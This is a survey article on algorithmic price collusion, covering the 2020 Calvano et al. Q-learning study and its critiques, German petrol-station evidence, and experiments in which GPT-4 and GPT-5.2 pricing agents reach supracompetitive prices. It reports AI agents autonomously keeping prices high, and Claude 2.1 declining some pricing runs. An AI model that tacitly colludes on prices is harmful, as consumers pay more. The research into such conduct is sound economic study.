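# How the 2020 Algorithmic Collusion Paper by Calzolari and Co-authors Shaped Field Studies and Language-Model Experiments

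## What the 2020 paper showed and what it left open

Economists use the term "algorithmic collusion" for pricing programs keeping prices high together without any agreement among the firms that run them. The idea grew out of tacit collusion, in which firms in a market with few sellers can sometimes keep prices high without talking to each other, because each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Competition law mostly leaves tacit collusion alone because the law targets explicit agreements and regulators have long thought that people rarely manage to collude tacitly. Between 2018 and 2020, economists and competition authorities argued over whether software would manage it more easily. They had in mind programs that use reinforcement learning, which try out prices, record the profit and gradually favour the more profitable ones. Sceptics such as Ulrich Schwalbe,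 Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis thought that such programs would struggle to coordinate.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tried it out in a simulated market. They measured the outcome against two benchmarks. At the competitive benchmark, which economists call the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, no seller could gain by changing only its own price if the market ran for a single period. The monopoly benchmark is the price that brings the sellers the most profit in total. Any price above the competitive benchmark is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. To place an outcome between the benchmarks, the authors use the profit gain:

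Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means competitive profit and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profit. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the paper, gives the underlying figures. At the competitive price of about 1.47, each seller earns 0.223 per period, and at the monopoly price of about 1.93, each earns 0.338. A Δ of 0.85 therefore means a profit of about 0.32.

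### The simulated market

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. In every period both set a price at the same moment. Buyers then divide among the two products and buying nothing, according to a logit formula, a standard model in which a lower price draws more buyers but never all of them. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

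and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

A pricing agent, the program that sets one seller's price, chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that starts just below the competitive benchmark and ends just above the monopoly one. Its memory holds only the two sellers' prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation, the agent stores an estimate of the long-run value of charging each of the 15 prices, so its table has 3,375 entries. The agent starts with no knowledge of demand and no model of its rival.

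Q-learning is the rule that updates the table. After each period it changes a single entry, the one for the situation and price that have just occurred:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best next value)

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the discount factor (what a unit of profit next period is worth now), and the best next value is the highest of the 15 entries for the new situation. If α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old value is 5.0, the profit is 0.30 and the best next value is 5.2, then the new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2) = 4.25 + 0.786 = 5.036. The price did slightly better than its old value implied, so its entry goes up slightly.

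Because last period's prices define the situation, the table can end up favouring a high price after both sellers priced high and a low price after one of them cut its price. This is a reward-punishment strategy, even though the rule contains no term for punishment.

An agent has to try prices that look bad to fill in the table, so Calvano and colleagues made each agent choose at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t. In the setting they examine most closely, α is 0.15 and β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so an agent still picks at random two times in three after 100,000 periods and less than one time in fifty after a million. A session ended once the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions at each setting, covering a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β.

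### High prices and the test for collusion

Across that grid, the average Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent, and at the representative setting it was about 85 percent. In a little over a quarter of the sessions, both agents settled on the same constant price. The rest ended with unequal prices, cycles, or both.

Calvano and colleagues do not treat high prices alone as proof of collusion, because software can also price high when it has failed to find a better price. They could point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning sellers held back output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to the future, so they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word collusion for high prices supported by a reward-punishment strategy, partly because a firm would soon drop software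 that kept missing easy profit.

Calzolari and co-authors also examined the agents' strategies. At the representative setting, about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each agent's final strategy was a best response to the other's in the situations that came up. Agents that did not play a best response lost very little by it, and the average loss across all sessions was 0.2 percent. The agents' strategies were almost never best responses in every situation their tables covered.

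The better-known evidence comes from the forced deviation test. Once learning had ended, Calvano and colleagues made one agent cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most that period given the rival's current price. Both agents then returned to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for instance, it dropped by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The agent that had cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and over 95 percent of the cuts were unprofitable, according to the paper. That figure appears to cover only sessions in which both sellers had reached the same price. The figure for all sessions, given in the online appendix, is 93.6 percent.

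In two further checks, the agents priced close to the competitive benchmark, which supports the authors' interpretation. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that later losses counted for little, Δ fell to 16 percent. When they removed the agents' memory, so that the agents could not punish rivals, Δ fell below 20 percent, and up to 12 points of what remained could come from the coarse list of prices.

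Calzolari and his co-authors then varied the market conditions. The table draws on their appendix, and its last column shows how often a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable.

| Market | Profit gain Δ | Sessions in which the cut did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers (baseline) | 85% | 94% |
| Three sellers | 64% | 88% |
| Four sellers | 56% | 90% |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 70% | 84% |
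| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 70% | 99% |
| Two sellers and a third that comes and goes | 57–58% | 43–45% |
| Two sellers, memory of two periods | 57% | 44% |

The figures for three and four sellers contrast with those from older laboratory experiments, in which people often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Unequal costs reduced Δ less than one might expect. It was still 71 percent when one seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's. The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the theory, because a price cut was profitable more often than not, yet the sellers still kept more than half of the possible gain. Something other than effective punishment must have supported at least part of those prices. Calzolari and his co-authors point out that the table of values is far larger in these cases, which leaves the agents with less experience of each situation.

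### Four claims and the authors' own caveats

The paper makes four claims that other researchers can test:

1. High prices arise without instruction and without communication.
2. Punishment of price cuts sustains them.
3. They survive more sellers, unequal sellers and uncertainty.
4. The result may matter in real markets.

The authors state the last claim cautiously, calling algorithmic collusion "more than a remote theoretical possibility" and describing their conclusions as tentative. Simulations can add little more support for that claim, so evidence has to come from actual sellers, such as the German petrol stations that economists studied next. The first claim extends naturally to other kinds of software, including the language models that set prices in later experiments.

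The authors' most serious caveat is that learning was slow. It took from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on the setting, and more than 1.5 million on average in the representative one. Even if a period lasted only minutes, that would take years. Agents began to raise prices well before they had finished learning, which shortens the wait but doesn't eliminate it. The market was also highly stylised. The authors added complications one at a time and never gave a seller lasting cost or demand shocks of its own. Such shocks would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was an attempt to undercut it or a response to a shock. All the agents were also Q-learners. The appendix pairs agents with different learning rates or different amounts of exploration, and Δ stays between 77 and 82 percent, but none of these tests pairs two different kinds of algorithm.

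A firm could train its software in a simulation first, as DeepMind trained its Go program before it played humans. Calzolari and co-authors tested how much of the training would carry over by pairing trained agents with new partners that had trained elsewhere and letting them keep learning without random exploration. Δ dropped from 85 percent to about 20, because the agents had mostly learned how to deal with one particular partner. Δ then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level.

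### Whether the punishment is real

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, replicated the 2020 results after translating the original Fortran code into Python. Profit gains were again 70 to 90 percent, and a price cut again led to a price war followed by a return to high prices. This rules out a programming error, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the results, which is what most of the criticism concerns.

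Den Boer and colleagues limited the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so that they could list every possible strategy. In their main experiment, both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time by the end, but only about 43 percent of runs had reached an equilibrium that included a reward and a punishment. They also constructed a pair of fixed strategies that passes the forced deviation test without being an equilibrium. When one seller cuts its price, both then charge the low price before returning to the high one, and the seller that cut ends up worse off. A price drop followed by a recovery therefore does not establish that punishment keeps prices high. The percentages may not carry over from two prices to the fifteen in the 2020 paper, and den Boer and colleagues do not claim that they do. They argue that the 2020 evidence leaves open whether punishment sustains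 the high prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, re-examined the 15-price market with 1,024 trained pairs. They confirmed that prices are high and that a one-period cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. Then they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival responded as if to a cut, lowering its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In nine pairs out of ten, the two strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 price combinations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The 2020 paper had reported nearly the same result in 92 percent of its sessions and took this as a sign that the agents reliably restart cooperation. It also argued that the return was not merely mechanical, because after a small cut both agents price below the cut before they recover, which looks odd for a system drifting back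 to rest but natural for a punishment. This overshooting shows that prices pass through low levels on the way back, but not that the low prices are a response to cheating in particular.

I think most economists would agree that a more damaging question is whether a cleverer deviation would be profitable, since the paper's own definition of collusion requires that it not be.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each rival's final strategy fixed and computed the best possible plan against it, over as many periods as needed. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. For five pairs of algorithms trained to the 2020 paper's own stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that half the sessions were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check covered only one step at a time. The 2020 text is consistent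 with that reading but doesn't settle it. It mentions best responses to the rival's strategy, but also solving linear equations, which fits a one-step check better. On present evidence, the punishment deters a simple price cut but may well fail to deter a planned series of cuts.

### Whether the design of the algorithm decides the result

Q-learning learns only from the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared it with an algorithm that also calculates what other prices would have earned. In their simple market, the extra calculation could bring prices down to the competitive level, while learning only from the charged price could leave them near the monopoly level. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, describes this contrast for algorithms that give no weight to future profit. Such algorithms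 cannot collude in the 2020 paper's sense, because the threat of later losses cannot influence them.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in a working paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*. They attribute the difference to exploration, since their own agents explore at random while those of Asker and colleagues explore mechanically. They maintain that agents learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. The low Δ of their impatient agents is consistent with this reply. But the reply does not address Asker and colleagues' finding that a modest change in design can remove the high prices. To make that change, a firm would need some estimate of demand, because it has to work out what it would have sold at prices it never charged.

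### Slow training and exploitable software

Den Boer and colleagues turned the 2020 paper's caveat about how long learning takes into an objection. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to the discounted total that the algorithm is meant to maximise. Collusion that begins after several hundred thousand periods is therefore worth almost nothing to the firm. A δ closer to 1 gives later profits more weight, but in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as δ approached 1.

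Faster algorithms are a partial answer. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic algorithms in the same market. These use neural networks to set prices on a continuous scale, and what they learn about one price also informs their estimates for nearby ones. They reached supracompetitive prices in about 50,000 periods. If they set one price an hour, that is roughly six years, compared with more than a century for a million periods. The faster learning came with weaker collusion, with an average Δ of only about 30 percent. One-period price cuts were unprofitable in just 36 percent of tests, although the profitable cuts gained at most about 1 percent.

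The other answer is to train the algorithm before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experimental study, treats this as standard practice because Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market. The rematching result limits how much this training can achieve, as does den Boer and colleagues' objection that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them.

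Why a firm would choose Q-learning remains an open question. Den Boer and colleagues compared it with Exp3, a simple and well-documented learning method with a guaranteed limit on its losses. They scored each seller on a version of Δ that counts discounted profit from the first period onwards. With δ = 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When one seller switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. At the 2020 paper's δ of 0.95, the switch made almost no difference because neither method has time to learn within 165 periods. Calvano and colleagues had argued that a fully trained agent offers little to exploit, but they left open what happens during training, the phase in which the Exp3 result falls. In Hettich's experiments, which the critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) summarises, a faster version of Q-learning built on a neural network likewise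 exploited a Q-learner, and the two did not collude.

The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Some companies use other kinds of reinforcement learning, but firms seldom disclose what their pricing software does.

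## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Petrol stations let economists look for the effect outside a simulation. German stations must report every price change to a public register within a minute, and software that learns from market data reached them around 2017, so the register covers the years before and after. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study how the software affected margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost). They concluded that margins rose only at stations with local rivals. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had the software.

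The 2020 paper gave the economists studying German petrol stations two predictions to test. If pricing agents learn to collude, margins should rise where the agents compete with each other. The rise should also come late, because the simulated agents learned very slowly. The two groups of economists were in close contact and wrote a survey together, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021).

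### Prices, margins and local markets

In a January 2021 draft of the petrol study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe data on 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, they averaged the weekday daytime price of the most common petrol, then subtracted tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage area. The remaining margin averaged 8.3 cents a litre, on a pump price of 1.36 euros. They had no sales figures, so neither profits nor the profit gain Δ can be calculated from their data.

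The team treated each five-digit postcode as a market. Of the 5,781 postcodes with a station, 2,094 had one station and 1,307 had two. About 94 percent of all stations had a competitor within 5 kilometres, so at least roughly half of the stations that were alone in their postcode must have had a competitor that close in another postcode. That would tend to make any difference between stations with and without rivals harder to detect. As a check, the team redrew the markets as circles with a radius of one kilometre, and its main results held.

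### Who had the software?

No public source lists the stations that bought pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how stations priced. The January 2021 draft uses three measures:

- how many times a day a station changes its price
- how large the changes are
- how quickly the station reacts when a rival changes its price

The team tested each week for a lasting shift in each measure at each station, and kept the week with the strongest statistical evidence. A station counts as an adopter if its strongest shifts in at least two measures fall within four weeks of each other. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) presented this method separately in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*.

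It identified 3,323 stations, about a fifth of the total, and more than half of their dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017. The shifts were moderate. Where the number of daily price changes shifted, it rose from six to nine on average, and where reaction time shifted, it fell from 64 minutes to 54.

In their 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, describe the revised measures used in the version that the journal accepted. These measures leave out the size of price changes and add how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and local weather. The share of adopters was again about 20 percent.

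The timing fits reports in the trade press, although one of those reports is doubtful. In December 2017, a German trade magazine wrote that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to stations since the summer, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. The timing could still be right because other suppliers had German customers. However, no outside record confirms that any particular station had the software.

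A station without software might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival that used it. Assad and colleagues point out that 390 two-station markets had only one apparent adopter, which would be odd if reacting to a rival often had this effect. In 69 markets the second station appeared to adopt after the first, and in about 30 both appeared to adopt in the same month. Those 30 are the most likely to be misclassified, and dropping them left the results much the same. The study's most striking estimates therefore depend on these roughly 100 markets, out of nearly 1,300.

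### Using the brand to isolate the effect

Before 2017, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition than other stations. A well-run station might buy software and also earn more for other reasons, while a station in trouble might buy it because its margins were falling. A simple before-and-after comparison does not separate these cases, and in the 2021 draft it shows almost no effect on margins, so any effect the study finds depends on how it corrects for them.

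The correction uses an instrument, which is a variable that makes adoption more likely but affects a station's margins only through adoption. Assad and colleagues based theirs on the behaviour of the station's brand. Brands such as Aral or Shell decide which technology to support, and they may train staff or pay part of the cost of new equipment. Those decisions aren't visible outside the companies either, so the team used the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to be an adopter. The researchers then estimated the effect on margins using only the variation in adoption predicted by that share, reasoning that a head office doesn't choose software because of conditions at one station.

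The reasoning fails if a brand affected its stations' margins in another way at the same time. For example, a head office that invests in pricing software may also take more control of prices or set higher targets. The instrument also relies on the same inferred shifts as the measure of adoption. If a brand told its stations to price differently without buying any software, researchers using this method could count the change as a wave of adoption and attribute whatever followed to software.

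As a check, the team replaced the station's own brand with a different one and found no effect, which is evidence against a general trend but not against simultaneous changes within the brand. They also used local broadband quality as the instrument, since most of the software runs online, and found somewhat larger effects in the same direction. This second check is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on brands. But the broadband data were too coarse to separate two stations in one postcode, so the check doesn't cover two-station markets, where the case for collusion is strongest.

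### The effect on margins

The table gives the January 2021 estimates. The ranges follow from the draft's standard errors.

| Comparison | Change in average margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no rival in the postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with a rival in the postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets, one adopter | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
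| Two-station markets, both adopters | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The 0.8-cent rise for all adopters is about 9 percent. The 3.2-cent rise in the last row is 38 percent, relative to two-station markets where neither station had adopted.

Assad and colleagues read the contrast between stations with and without rivals as a sign that the software changed competition. If it only predicted demand or followed wholesale costs better, stations without rivals should gain too. The argument is sound, but the estimate for those stations is too imprecise to support it alone, since its range includes the 0.9 cents found for stations with rivals. Two-station markets provide stronger evidence, because the software made no detectable difference when one station adopted it but a large difference when both did. To explain this, better forecasting would have to work only when both stations had it.

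The estimated size of the effect changed between versions. In the 2020 draft, which used a petrol blend with more ethanol, Assad and her co-authors put it at 28 percent for markets where both stations adopted. For the accepted version, Clark and Ershov give "almost 40 percent" in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, and about 15 percent for adopters overall. The announcement of a July 2024 talk by Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gives 30 percent. The abstract of the published article gives only the direction. These differences seem less worrying beside the range in the table, about 10 to 66 percent of the starting margin, but the direction of the effect is still more certain than any one figure.

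### A rise that came late

To test the prediction about slow learning, Assad and colleagues split the two-adopter effect by the time since both stations had adopted. Margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. In markets with one adopter, margins stayed flat.

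The order of events counts against the explanation that the software priced high because it had not yet learned to compete. In that case, margins should have started high and then fallen.

The evidence on timing is limited. The data stop in December 2018, so the estimate for "after a year" comes only from markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017. Those early markets may have differed from the rest, which could explain part of the apparent growth.

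The delay also matches the simulations less closely than it first seems to. Assad and colleagues compare it with the first 500,000 simulated periods, during which the agents' profits barely moved. Those periods would take at least a year if each lasted a few minutes, but Frick notes that German stations changed prices only about once an hour. At nine changes a day, a station makes about 3,300 changes a year, too few to try every entry in the 2020 paper's Q-learning table even once.

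The German software may have had a head start, since Clark and Ershov say such programs begin by training on past data. The year's delay could reflect learning by software, but people could also have caused it, as owners may have gradually noticed that price cuts no longer won them customers. The 2021 draft cites human cartels in vitamins and Canadian bread that took a long time to raise prices, and a similar case among Australian petrol stations.

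### How stations answered a price cut

Assad and colleagues also looked for signs that stations punished price cuts. When both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one responded to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The increase was 6 points in the first six months and 23 after a year. Stations did not follow price rises any faster, and may have followed them less often.

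Undercutting also became rarer. In markets where neither station had adopted the software, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10 percent of days. After both adopted it, that share fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, in effect to zero. A 10 percent share cannot fall that far, so the estimate is best read as showing that undercutting became much less common. The authors suggest that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival immediately cuts its price too.

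This result may partly reflect how the team identified adopters, since one of its measures was how quickly a station reacted to rivals. That measure doesn't explain why the change appeared for price cuts but not for price rises, so this difference is stronger evidence than the faster reactions alone.

The German evidence falls short of the forced deviation test because researchers could not order a station to cut its price, and without sales figures they could not tell whether a cut was profitable. Ordinary competitors also match a rival's lower price to keep their customers. Clark and Ershov cautiously call the behaviour "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price matching.

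### High prices without learned collusion

How the software set prices remains unknown. The 2021 draft discusses one published description, of a program by a2i, which by its own account had no German customers. The program collects data such as prices, sales and traffic, uses a neural network to predict outcomes, and then sets prices to meet the station's goals. It takes rivals' prices as inputs but doesn't model the rivals, and the description mentions neither Q-learning nor deliberate experiments with prices. Assad and colleagues think it is closer to passive learning from past data. In theory, a passive learner that maximises only its current profit cannot arrive at a collusive equilibrium, though one that plans a series of prices might.

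Much simpler programs can also raise prices. If seller 2 in the 2020 paper's simulated market uses a one-line program that instantly copies seller 1's price, seller 1 can't win customers from its rival by cutting its price. Seller 1's best choice is then the monopoly price of about 1.93, at which each seller earns 0.338 instead of the competitive 0.223. Neither seller has learned anything, and the program has no memory of past behaviour.

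Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, develop this kind of explanation from data on online retailers, some of which can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, simple pricing programs can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article MacKay co-wrote, argues that this harm is separate from collusion and needs its own legal response. Musolff also studied simple repricing software, used by Amazon sellers. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Musolff found patterns consistent with tacit collusion, so rules that only react to a rival's price may be enough to produce them.

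Assad and colleagues tested one prediction of Brown and MacKay's model, that prices should be highest where one seller has much better technology than the other. Margins at German stations without software did not change significantly when their rival adopted it, and Assad and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to fit this market. Their test is less informative about markets where two fast stations match each other's price cuts, which is where margins rose. The delay before margins rose is the best evidence against a fixed matching rule, which should raise margins from the first day. It is weaker evidence if owners needed time to learn how much the rule allowed them to charge.

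Another possibility, perhaps the hardest to dismiss, is that the stations shared a software supplier. If both bought the same program, it could coordinate their prices without either copy learning to collude. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not see which software each station used, and they call on competition authorities to carry out a census. Evidence from other markets supports this concern. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of batteries that trade on electricity markets, finds that bids move together more closely in regions where fewer companies supply the bidding software. It also cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim on rental housing, where a common pricing program took competitors' profits into account.

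Sellers can end up charging high prices even if they use separate programs and ignore future profits. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two sellers who estimate demand from past data and maximise only their current profit. Their prices settle at the competitive level in the long run, but from time to time both sellers raise prices to collusive levels before cutting them again. Average margins across about 100 German markets cannot show whether individual markets went through such episodes.

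Readers of the German study have disagreed about how much it proves. The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* rated the 2020 draft as "weak positive" evidence, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argued that the same draft's results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted to collude. The cautious rating fits better, because the study gives good evidence that margins rose when competing stations both changed how they priced, but weaker evidence that their software had learned to collude. The authors state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

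The results also come from a market that has since changed. Under a rule introduced in 2026, German stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon.

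## Language models set prices in the same simulated market

The most serious practical objection to the 2020 paper was that its agents learned slowly, needing more than a million periods of trial and error. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text before it sets any prices, and then replies to instructions in ordinary language, called prompts. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether such models would also arrive at high prices. Their first runs used OpenAI's GPT-4. They have revised the paper several times, most recently in August 2026, and have added runs with a newer model.

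They kept the 2020 paper's demand formula, two equal products and unit cost, changing only the scale, so the paper's benchmarks still apply. Quantities are 100 times larger, which makes competitive profit 22.29 per period and monopoly profit 33.75. The unit cost varies between runs (1, 3.2 or 10), presumably so that the result doesn't depend on one set of numbers. The figures below are all scaled to a cost of 1.

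### How an agent sets a price

In each period, each seller's program sends the model a single prompt. The prompt begins with the task, to maximise the user's long-run profit, and then gives the unit cost and a price above which nobody would buy. It also includes two text files that the model wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It ends with a record of up to 100 past periods, showing both sellers' prices and that seller's sales and profit. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price.

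The agents may set any price, not just one of 15. A run lasts 300 periods, which would take twelve and a half days at one price an hour. The prompt contains no demand formula, no mention that the rival is a program, and no suggestion to punish low prices or avoid price wars. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues first tested whether each of five models could set prices in a market with no competitors. Only GPT-4 settled on the most profitable price, doing so within 100 periods in all three of its runs. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 stopped early because the model declined to recommend prices that might "take advantage of consumers". GPT-4's success makes incompetence a less likely explanation for its high prices in later experiments, though setting prices is much easier without a rival.

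In a further test without a rival, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept both files of notes, but in only six when the researchers erased them after every period.

### Two prompts, two price levels

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed under one of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to explore many pricing strategies. The first, here called the profit prompt, also told them to "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

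Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times in December 2023 and January 2024, and averaged the last 50 periods of each run. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices than the undercutting prompt, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and to profits close to the monopoly benchmark. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and an average profit of 28.62. The pattern held when demand shifted at random and when one product was better than the other.

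The small change in wording seems to have affected how much weight the agents gave to information about demand that they had under both prompts. Only the undercutting prompt tells the agent how demand works, and that kind of information lowered prices in Asker and colleagues' simulations. To check whether this explained the difference, Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more. Agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

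The two prompts also differ in how much risk they encourage, so the gap can't be attributed to the remark about undercutting alone. An auction experiment better isolates the effect of wording. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. The prompts were identical except that one included the true statement that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other included the true statement that higher bids win more often. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first prompt and 0.6 percent with the second, which is close to the zero profit expected from competitive bidding.

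These results are good but imperfect support for the 2020 paper's claim that high prices arise without instruction. Nobody told the agents to keep prices high, but how high they went depended on the instructions. Unlike the Q-learning agents, language models also start with prior knowledge. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that writing about competition law in a model's training text, including academic papers, could influence how it sets prices.

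### A newer model and its profit gain

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, again with 21 runs. The average price was 1.79, between the benchmarks of 1.47 and 1.92, and the average profit was 27.19. The profit gain follows from the formula in the 2020 paper:

Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 / 11.46 ≈ 0.43

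Median profit was higher, at 29.19, which gives a Δ of about 60 percent. The table shows Δ, calculated the same way, for the other experiments for which the paper states profits. The middle row comes from a variant of the undercutting prompt that included an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit.

| Agents and prompt | Runs | Average price | Average profit | Δ at the average | Δ at the median |
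|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 21 | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, early profit preferred | 12 | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% | 60% |

All of these are well below the 85 percent that Q-learning reached, but the comparison is rough. The Q-learning figure comes from agents that had finished very long training, while the language models had 300 periods whether or not they had settled. The range of prices in the 2020 paper also stopped just above the monopoly benchmark, so a Q-learning agent could not lose much by pricing too high, whereas a language model could. Comparing both after 300 periods would also reveal little, because a Q-learning agent is still choosing almost entirely at random at that point.

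GPT-5.2 charged more on average than GPT-4 did under the undercutting prompt, yet earned less. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period, each would have earned about 32.5 under the demand formula, for a Δ of nearly 90 percent. The actual profit was far lower, so prices must have varied a good deal between the two sellers, between runs or between periods. The average price therefore overstates how well the agents sustained joint profit.

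A Δ of around one half can also arise without collusion. Two sellers that picked at random from the 2020 paper's 15 prices would earn about 28 each on this scale, a Δ of roughly 50 percent, because most of those prices are above the competitive one. GPT-5.2 did not choose at random and was not limited to a list of prices, but a profit gain of this size is not enough on its own to distinguish collusion from sellers' failure to find their best price.

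### What counts as collusion

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly than Calvano and colleagues did in 2020. They adopt the definition from Abada, Harrington and colleagues, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to do so. By this standard, the GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 results qualify if prices settle above 1.47. Calvano and colleagues also require a reward-punishment strategy.

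The paper's wording has changed in line with this distinction. In the 2024 abstract, Fish and colleagues wrote that the agents "autonomously collude". By May 2025, they had changed this to "quickly and autonomously reach supracompetitive prices and profits", which fits the evidence better. The August 2026 version still describes GPT-5.2's behaviour as autonomous algorithmic collusion, but in the broad sense.

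The choice of definition also affects how to read the variant prompt in the table. Fish and colleagues take the nearly unchanged prices as a sign that the result is robust. Under the 2020 paper's definition, the same prices could be evidence against collusion, because impatient Q-learning agents had priced close to the competitive benchmark. But the variant prompt asked for much less impatience than those agents had. It still asked for profit over many periods and never specified how much less later profit was worth.

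### Planting a plan in the agent's notes

To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans, which contained 88,419 sentences across the 42 main runs. In slides for a talk, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) report that plans to avoid a price war were 1.5 times as likely to come from the profit prompt as from the undercutting prompt. Sentences about undercutting were much more common under the undercutting prompt.

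A model's stated reasons need not be what drives its choices, so the researchers devised a test they call implantation:

1. They returned a finished run to the start of one of periods 2 to 13.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights.
3. They let the agent set its price for that period and compared it with the price in the original run.

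Over 3,024 such restarts, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Fish and colleagues calculate this as about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, the gap between cost and the monopoly price, though by the benchmarks above it is closer to 4 percent. The rise was 0.058 under the undercutting prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take the smaller rise as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars.

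The authors acknowledge that erasing the insights file could also have changed prices. In a second set of restarts, they implanted sentences in favour of undercutting and erased the insights in the same way, and prices fell by 0.038. Since the file was missing in both sets, the gap of about 0.077 between them must come from the sentences. This is convincing evidence that what the agents write in their plans affects what they charge.

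It is less clear that worry about price wars keeps prices high later on. The restarts are all within the first 13 periods, while the high prices in the main results come from periods 251 to 300. Few of the original sentences mention price wars, and the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

### How strongly the agents respond to a price cut

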